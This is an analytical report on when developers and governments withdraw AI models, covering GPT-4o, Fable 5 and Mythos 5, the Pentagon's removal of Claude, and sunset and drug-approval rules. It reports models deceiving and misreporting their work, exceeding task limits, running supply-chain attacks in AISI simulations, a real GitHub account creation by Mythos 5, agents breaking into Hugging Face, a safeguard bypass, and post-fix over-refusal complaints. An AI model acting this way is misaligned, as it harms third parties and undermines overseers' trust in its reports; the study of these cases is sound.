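The qualities that people missed were close to the ones that worried critics. The week of the outcry, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In dozens of them, the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. The New York Times examined 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who had briefly become convinced he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessors, so removing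 GPT-4o had probably made ChatGPT somewhat safer, even though the company had done it to simplify the product. Restoring GPT-4o gave the riskier model back to the people most attached to it.

Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. In November, seven more lawsuits alleged that the model had contributed to suicides or severe delusions and that OpenAI had released it too quickly despite internal warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death.

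GPT-4o stayed available to paying users for more than five months after the first of these lawsuits. If fear of blame mainly determined when companies withdraw models, we would expect named victims and a court case to have led OpenAI to retire it sooner. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it cited low use and better successors and did not mention the lawsuits. Its actual reasons remain uncertain, because a company defending itself in court has a strong incentive not to call its own product dangerous.

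OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice, and did not reverse the decision. The main difference from August 2025 was that nearly everyone had already stopped using it. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and kept GPT-4o as an option, so new users started on GPT-5 and had no reason to rely on the older model, while existing users could switch when it suited them. This steadily reduced the number of people a withdrawal would upset.

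A gradual transition over half a year is a sensible way to retire a harmless model, but it suits a dangerous one much less well. The users most attached to the model leave last, so the transition protects everyone except them. If the lawsuits' claims about how GPT-4o caused harm are correct, these may also be the users it was most likely to hurt.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where few people still used it, but at that point made no change to the API, the service through which other companies build its models into their own software. People could therefore still use GPT-4o in products that did not carry OpenAI's name. Businesses had probably built far more on the API than on ChatGPT, and those dependencies were harder to see.

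### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to defend computer systems against attack. Both products were offline for all users three days later.

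Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House on Thursday 11 June. Senior officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily.

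*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on the Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a written order under the export control laws, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the order to require the company to get approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

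The order did not cover American users. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

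The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and acted "reluctantly" after the company refused, as the Miami Herald reports. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source who said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything. Fortune (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

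Part of the disagreement may be about wording. Officials could have spent a day urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 without giving it the evidence, and the company could have declined to withdraw the model but been willing to repair it. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the two models running until it had a legal order to stop.

Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Officials said it unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic called it narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. The company also said that it knew of no bypass that had led to harm, and that no tester had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with a fault of this size, they would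 stop almost all new releases.

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but its argument is correct in principle, because withdrawing a model prevents only the harm that the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested several older, less capable models, including some from competitors, and that they matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. If so, switching off Fable 5 did very little to limit attackers.

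But the officials had a reasonable reply. Amazon had found this method in at most two days, and nobody could know on 12 June whether somebody else would soon find a more dangerous one. Both products ran on a model that Anthropic itself considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Three days without a reported attack were no evidence either way. An official who thought a few weeks offline would cost little and a serious attack might cost billions could justify a pause while somebody checked, for the same reasons that made the pause the best option in the earlier example.

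The pause lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

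Fable 5's new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5 now refused basic questions in biology and was more restricted in coding. For these users, the dispute ended with a repair that had permanent drawbacks, but Anthropic could at least offer it quickly. It would have taken far longer if the fault had been in the model rather than the safeguards around it.

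Both sides also had reasons to settle. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the government could have endangered (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and quicker warnings about new bypasses.

Anthropic also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The criteria would be how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily someone could find it. There was no agreed scale in June, so each side could call the same finding minor or grave. The first criterion favours the argument Anthropic had just been making, but with a common scale the two sides would at least have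 known what they were disagreeing about.

### Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, whereas the American military had spent more than a year coming to rely on Claude. Palantir, a software contractor, started offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, and later built it into Maven, a platform the military uses in operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that relying on a single model, whichever company made it, had been a mistake.

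The withdrawal began with a dispute over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted terms that would stop the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military work, and allowed six months to move its services to another provider.

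The Pentagon made the label official on 5 March, "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026). Its forces were using Claude in the war with Iran around the same time, according to a CBS report described in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

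The department went on using Claude in combat for weeks after calling it a national security risk. These positions can be consistent, because the officials objected that Anthropic might restrict how they used the model, not that the model gave dangerous answers. They may have considered each extra month with Claude a small risk compared with losing a working tool in the middle of a war. They would presumably have judged this differently if they had thought Claude was about to identify the wrong targets.

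In late August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, the work was not finished. By July the Pentagon seems to have been working to a slightly later deadline, since *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (TechNews, 2026) describes an Air Force laboratory's deadline of 1 September as earlier than the department's own. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

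Michael also said that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". If he is right, the delay came from many smaller uses rather than from Maven, the most important and best-known one. Hidden dependencies could explain this, because a project team can plan to replace a platform that everybody knows about but has to search for the rest. The smaller uses could also have been known but hard to replace.

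It is harder to judge how much the Pentagon lost. Sankar said the change had not hampered operations, and Michael said that soldiers using Maven much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But neither had much reason to describe a difficult transition, since Michael was defending his own department's decision and Sankar's company sells Maven.

One official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, where staff could not build AI agents or connect a model to their email. A better model would not have removed those limits, so the comparison is not a fair test of the replacements either.

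Anthropic challenged the label in court in March, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). By then the Pentagon had moved its work to other suppliers and would have had to pay to move it back, so a victory for Anthropic would not have restored the earlier position.

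A system that really is dangerous can keep doing harm during the seven months it takes to remove. In the worked example, where the expected harm is $20 million a year, those seven months add nearly $12 million. A manager who decides to withdraw the system based on a full year's risk will therefore avoid less than half of that first year's expected harm.

### Speed, reversal and replacement

The table treats the two removals of GPT-4o separately, because they turned out so differently.

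| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Claude in classified systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | About 4 days | 15 months | 21 months | 3 days | Over a year |
| Notice to users | None | None | 15 days | None | 6 months |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | US government | US government, as customer |
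| Main stated reason | Flattery, after complaints | Simpler product | Little use, better successors | Bypass of safeguards | Contract terms |
| Time from decision to removal | About 2 days | Same day as GPT-5's launch | 15 days | Hours | About 7 months |
| Reversed? | No | Yes, within days | No | Yes, after 19 days | No |
| Replacement | Earlier version | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Older Claude models | ChatGPT, Grok and others |

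The table only partly supports the view that dependencies decide how hard a withdrawal is. The two products that had been in use for only a few days were withdrawn almost at once, while the military took seven months to remove a model it had used for over a year. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in a single day after 15 months, even though ChatGPT had far more users than the Pentagon did.

A better explanation for the difference is who had to do the work of adapting to the withdrawal. OpenAI left that work to its customers, as in a scheduled retirement, so it could act before any of them had started. The Pentagon was the customer, so it had to find every use of Claude, replace it and keep operations going in the meantime.

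Public anger helped to end OpenAI's April update and, less than four months later, led the company to reverse its August removal. In April, screenshots of absurd praise showed people what was wrong with the model. After the August removal, people could see what they had lost, but nobody could point to a person whom the change had protected. This attribution asymmetry probably helps to explain why OpenAI reversed the removal so quickly, even though it described GPT-5 as the less sycophantic model.

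The sceptics are right that all of these withdrawals happened and that none caused a lasting disaster for the people who relied on the models. But in every case, users had another model to use instead. ChatGPT's users moved to another OpenAI model, and the military moved to other companies' models that do much the same job. Only the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took away the most capable model its users had and left them with something weaker, and that lasted less than three weeks. None of these cases shows what would happen if an organisation had to go back to working without AI.

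These withdrawals are also weak evidence of how developers respond to danger. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, and the Pentagon dropped Claude over a contract. OpenAI did have safety concerns about the April update, but the public was annoyed, a replacement was ready, and withdrawing the update lost the company only a few days' work. No developer in these cases withdrew an established, profitable model solely because it judged the model too dangerous.

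Fable 5 is the closest case to a test of whether a company would withdraw a model voluntarily, since officials asked Anthropic to do so and it kept the model running. Customers' dependence on the model cannot explain much of that decision, because it was two days old when the talks began. Anthropic may have resisted because it did not want to lose the revenue or publicity from its best model, which it had just launched. It may equally have thought the warning was wrong, and its later tests give that explanation some support.

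## Whether developers and governments would withdraw a model on warning signs alone

In September 2026, because of its own safety tests, OpenAI dropped a model it was about to release. No one was known to have been harmed, and no government had ordered the decision. This is the best evidence so far that a developer will act on warning signs alone. But no customer had used the model, and a company can drop an unreleased product much more easily than one people rely on.

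### Models held back before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also fell short on staying within the limits of its task. OpenAI cancelled the launch and decided to work on making its next models safer.

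By cancelling, OpenAI gave up a launch shortly before its developer conference. However, a model that misreports its work is also a poor product, because customers have to check everything it tells them. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel, so we can't tell what it would have done if those reasons had conflicted.

Google seemed to have more to lose by waiting, since it had gone nearly a year without a new flagship model while its rivals moved ahead. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that on 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. Google also joined the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. But it had planned from the start to expand access after more testing, and 13 days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers,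 businesses, scientists and consumers could use it. Because this was a staged release, it is weak evidence of whether Google would withdraw a model.

OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6 Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay in early August, and OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards less than a month later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and if that is correct, the delay worked as it should.

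In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, academics welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But carmakers face a harder decision when the cars are already on the road, as General Motors did with its ignition switches.

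### Promises about models already in service

The leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. The frameworks deal mainly with what must happen before a release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised not to "develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. "Deploy" could include continuing to offer a model, but a company could easily read it as covering only the launch.

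Anthropic was more explicit in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a deployed model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the company would first try temporary ones. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

Axios notes that Anthropic had also promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections. The same argument applies to withdrawing a model from sale. A company can change its own promises when they become hard to keep, although Anthropic at least did so publicly, which allowed critics to object.

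Most of the measures that developers describe for use after launch keep the model running. OpenAI says its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on monitoring after launch and enforcement against users' accounts. These measures make sense for misuse, because a developer can ban one hacker without affecting anyone else. They don't help much when the fault is in the model, because a model that misreports its work will also misreport it to honest customers.

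### Why withdrawal costs more than cancellation

On 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published worrying results about GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. AISI had given the model a simulated cybersecurity exercise. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model often attacked software projects outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code and invented people to submit it for review, and in some runs it argued against accurate security warnings. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach everyone whose software relied on the project.

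| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Status on 28 September 2026 | Not yet released | On sale for 25 days |
| Who tested it | OpenAI | AISI |
| Main warning sign | Went beyond its task and misreported its work | Attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs |
| OpenAI's decision | Cancel | Keep on sale |

Both decisions may have been right. AISI had switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which customers cannot do, and OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than the older model. But the consequences of acting were also very different. After the cancellation, customers still had GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-6 Astra, they would have had to go back to an older model or move to a competitor, and some might not have returned. One competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had come out within the previous few days, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google pulls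 back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*.

A withdrawal is also harder to explain to investors than a cancelled launch, because it ends sales that already appear in the accounts, not just sales they had hoped for. Lawyers can also ask why the company released the product. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

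Investors also have reason to want a dangerous model withdrawn, because a disaster could cost them far more than a few months' sales. Merck withdrew a $2.5 billion medicine when it had clear evidence of injury. But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its model could do $5 trillion of damage, the owners have no financial reason to care about the other $4 trillion, so they will accept more risk than the public should.

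Developers are also heavy users of their own models. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A Google executive told Mills that many Google staff were relying on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems before any customer had it. A developer that stopped using its newest model would slow its own work, including its safety research and the search for a fix.

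A developer that stops using its newest model loses only that model's advantage over the previous one. Anthropic's engineers, for example, could go back to an older Claude instead of writing everything by hand. A developer can also withdraw a model from sale and keep using it internally. A developer that relies on its own models therefore has a strong reason to keep using a risky one internally, but only a weak reason to keep selling it.

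### Why ambiguous evidence favours keeping a model

The AISI results looked alarming but could have innocent explanations. GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation. It often asked for permission before attacking, always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as a yes. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found that it completed far more attacks than Sol (29.2% of runs against 6.3%). The tests covered different situations, so both results can be correct, and a developer can choose which to emphasise.

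AISI also had an incident outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises with access to the real internet and some safety filters off, and found 19 instances of AI agents taking unapproved action. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as part of an attempted supply-chain attack on a real project. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, the attempts failed, no harm is known, and it is unclear how far the model understood that its targets were real.

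An innocent explanation of a model's motives does not always make the model safer to use. If Mythos 5 thought it was still in an exercise, its intentions look better, but the person who maintains the project is in the same danger either way. An agent that cannot tell an exercise from reality may be unsafe for that reason alone.

A series of weak warnings can add up to a strong one, and a company may not notice if it discusses them one at a time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous and would withdraw it at 20%. A warning sign then appears that is 1.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The odds of danger rise from 5:95 to 7.5:95, which is a chance of about 7%. If more signs of the same strength follow, and they are independent, the odds after n signs are

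(5 ÷ 95) × 1.5^n

which gives a chance of 21% after four signs and 29% after five. The developer should withdraw the model after the fourth. But if its staff find an innocent explanation for each sign and go back to 5% before considering the next, they will never get above 7%. They make much the same mistake as the manager who reviews a system one year at a time.

Real warning signs are seldom independent. If a model misbehaves in five tests because it recognises all of them as tests, the five results provide little more evidence than one. Developers also have to count reassuring results, because a developer that added up only the bad ones would withdraw almost every model. The calculation is a reason to keep a running total of the evidence of danger, which reassuring results can lower.

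Even a developer that accepts a warning will usually try a patch first, because it is much cheaper than withdrawal. AISI told GPT-6 Astra more plainly that anything not on its list was out of bounds, then reran the ten scenarios most likely to set off an attack. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If a patch reduced the danger in the earlier worked example by the same proportion, the expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to about $3 million. That is less than the system's benefit of $5 million a year, so withdrawal would no longer be worthwhile over any period.

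This reasoning is sound if the patch works as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. Barez cautions that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the underlying cause. A patch might stop a model from attacking software projects but leave it just as likely to exceed its instructions in other ways. The developer would then have removed the warning sign but only part of the danger.

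Developers can also argue, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that withdrawing a model achieves little while similar ones are available. That argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour rather than misuse. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in AISI's tests, so customers who went back to it might well have been safer, although AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

Anthropic's assessments of its own models show how gradual a warning can be. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it added that the evidence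 could still plausibly support the old rating. One such change hardly calls for withdrawing a model, but several together might, and each would probably look just as small.

METR reviewed that assessment in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of their training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. This is reassuring about the models Anthropic had in July 2026, but much less so about later ones, because METR's judgement relies on limits on capability that developers are working hard to remove.

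### What a withdrawal leaves running

People can keep using copies of an open-weight model even after its developer withdraws it. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying such a model in 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

The developer of a hosted model can cut off customers and still run the model itself. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, and considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model's own actions can still affect people outside. In June, one of OpenAI's test agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, and in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts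 AI models.

Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model played a key role in the July attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI also suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools, according to Stanciuc. These decisions show that a developer will sometimes give up a model or a line of research that its own staff use. But they followed a break-in with a known victim, so OpenAI was responding to visible harm.

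Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are arguing about whether internal use is a safe compromise. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and people's control over it is widening dangerously fast. In a summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), some sources describe models that could not be contained even in internal tests. Staff are considering whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

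The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so we can't tell how common their view is. Their doubts still support the idea that developers will hold back unreleased models. They are weaker evidence about whether developers would withdraw a released model, because most of the debate concerns models that customers have never had. If these companies keep their strongest models to themselves, outsiders will find it harder to see warning signs or know whether anyone acted on them.

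Withdrawing a model also leaves its past work in place. If Anthropic discovered that a version of Claude had been adding subtle security flaws to the code it wrote, switching it off would prevent new flaws but not remove the old ones. Engineers would have to find and check everything the model had written, probably with another model's help. The longer a company waits, the more code there is to check, so early withdrawal is especially valuable for this kind of fault.

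### Governments as regulators and as customers

A government that regulates AI companies doesn't lose sales when one of them withdraws a model. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June came before any reported harm, so at least one government will act on warning signs alone. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and few people could have come to depend on it.

Since then, the US government has done more testing before models are released. It was among the first to test GPT-6 Astra, and Google put Argon through the government's voluntary process. Early tests give officials a chance to raise concerns while a delay would cause little disruption. They may also make a later withdrawal more awkward, because officials who saw the test results and raised no objection would have to explain what they had missed.

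The UK's AISI can advise a company but cannot order it to withdraw a model. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the launch but published its results 25 days afterwards. In the US, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This ability would help in an emergency, but somebody would still have to decide that the evidence was strong enough to use it.

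When a government is also a customer, withdrawing a model disrupts the government's work too. The Pentagon kept using Claude in combat for weeks after declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it has since moved its classified work to models from OpenAI, xAI and others. If a tester found a serious fault in one of those models, an order to withdraw it everywhere would disrupt the government's own forces. Officials might well exempt military use, even though a fault could do the most damage there.

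Government departments can also disagree. In early September 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "we trust Anthropic", and two days later the Pentagon repeated that the company was a supply-chain risk. Each department judged the company by its own dispute with it. A warning about a widely used model would probably divide departments similarly, with those that depended on the model asking for more evidence.

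### What would decide the question

The clearest evidence that developers will act on warning signs alone would be if a company, citing a test result, withdrew a model that had been earning money for months, with no successor ready, no known victim and no government order. The evidence would be stronger if the company also stopped using the model internally. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra meets most of these conditions, but OpenAI had not yet earned anything from the model.

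It is harder to show that developers would not act, because keeping a model after a warning may be the right decision. A fair test would compare a company's standards before and after release. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet its standard for staying within its task and reporting honestly on its work. Testers often improve their methods after a model is released, so a model already in service could later turn out to have the same fault to the same degree. If OpenAI kept selling the older model without patching it to meet the standard, we would know that it accepts more danger from a product its customers already have than from a new one.

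Outsiders could make this comparison only if the company published both results. They would also need to know when its staff first saw the warning, because a company can present a safety withdrawal as an ordinary retirement or delay it until a successor is ready. The equivalent test for a government would be whether it ordered the withdrawal of a model its own armed forces were using, without exempting them.

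## Which rules and preparations make withdrawal easier

Most measures that make withdrawal easier have to be taken before anyone wants to withdraw the system. An organisation can set an end date for a system, write down what would count as a reason to stop, and keep another way of doing the work. Governments can require these steps or help pay for a replacement. Several of these measures have long been used outside AI, with more modest results than their supporters hoped.

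### Permission that expires

A sunset clause ends a law, agency or permission on a set date unless somebody renews it, which should help against both status quo bias and fear of blame.

Under a sunset law, a state board expires unless the legislature acts to keep it. Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and most other US states followed. According to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), auditors or legislative staff usually review each board every four to twelve years. They interview its members, go through its accounts and complaints, and recommend renewal, changes, a merger or closure.

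Expiry dates do not seem to have made endings common. Baugus and Bose collected results from 11 states, where 104 of the 505 boards and laws under review (21%) ended. But 79 of the 104 were in Ohio, which reviews many small and temporary committees. In the other ten states, only 25 of 231 ended, or about 11%. Lewis's federal agencies, most of which had no expiry date, ended at a rate of about 3.8% a year, or 14% over four years and 37% over twelve. The comparison is rough because Lewis studied fairly young agencies and states can also close a board between reviews.

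The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7%) and merged or transferred the work of another 54. In 2025 the legislature ended the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, then gave the lottery to the licensing department, so the commission was replaced and the lottery continued.

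Each review also takes several hundred to several thousand hours, according to an estimate by Baugus and Bose. The Texas commission calculates that it returns $17 for every $1 it receives, but it is judging its own work. A 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A more recent study, summarised by one of its researchers in Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is much more favourable. It links these laws to a rise of about 27% in economic output per person within ten years. That seems implausibly large for reviews of licensing boards, and the estimate shrank when the researchers left out states that had no good match for comparison. It is more plausible that, as they also found, the gains came mostly from the first rounds of review,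 which cleared out the weakest agencies, and then faded as the remaining agencies learned how to pass.

The same study found that expiring regulations succeeded most clearly in Tennessee, where new regulations lapse within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* also found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of state regulation more than other kinds of review did. So expiry may work better on individual rules than on whole agencies, perhaps because a rule has no staff to defend it. An AI system has no staff of its own either, but it may have a supplier that might defend it.

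Expiry has two less obvious drawbacks. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that interest groups add their own demands to renewal bills because legislators feel they must pass those bills. A supplier could similarly use the renewal of an AI system to sell extra features. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) also cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses pass more easily. A hospital board may likewise approve a risky system because the approval lasts only a year, then renew it every year.

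A hospital that runs 40 AI systems and spends 50 hours a year reviewing each would need roughly one full-time employee for the reviews. It could save money by reviewing only the systems that could seriously hurt somebody. Letting contracts renew automatically would save more, but each system would then stay in use unless somebody objected, which the expiry date was supposed to prevent.

### Approval that depends on later proof

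Conditional approval lets people use a product before the evidence is complete, provided that someone completes it later. American drug regulators have the longest experience with this. About 200 medicines are now on sale under the FDA's accelerated procedure, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026).

The condition was often weakly enforced. *Study* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports research finding that companies missed the deadline for more than half of the follow-up trials of medicines approved between 2012 and mid-2021, and faced few consequences. The American public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on medicines whose trials were overdue, according to MedCity News.

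In December 2022, while the FDA was still trying to withdraw Makena, Congress allowed the agency to require that a follow-up trial be under way before it approves a medicine. Previously, the FDA could not refuse a medicine solely because the trial was not under way, a senior FDA official explains in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval*. Starting the trial before approval matters because patients may avoid a randomised trial once the medicine is on sale, as the patient representative at the Makena hearing warned.

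Companies seem to have responded. Of 11 new medicines that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory trial under way or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that cancer trials finished sooner if they began before approval. Better-organised companies may both start trials earlier and finish them faster, so the early start probably does not explain the whole difference.

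The law also created a faster withdrawal procedure, which the FDA first used on Pepaxto, a medicine for a blood cancer. That withdrawal took seven months from the agency's proposal to its final order in February 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides' Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures*. Makena's withdrawal had taken two and a half years.

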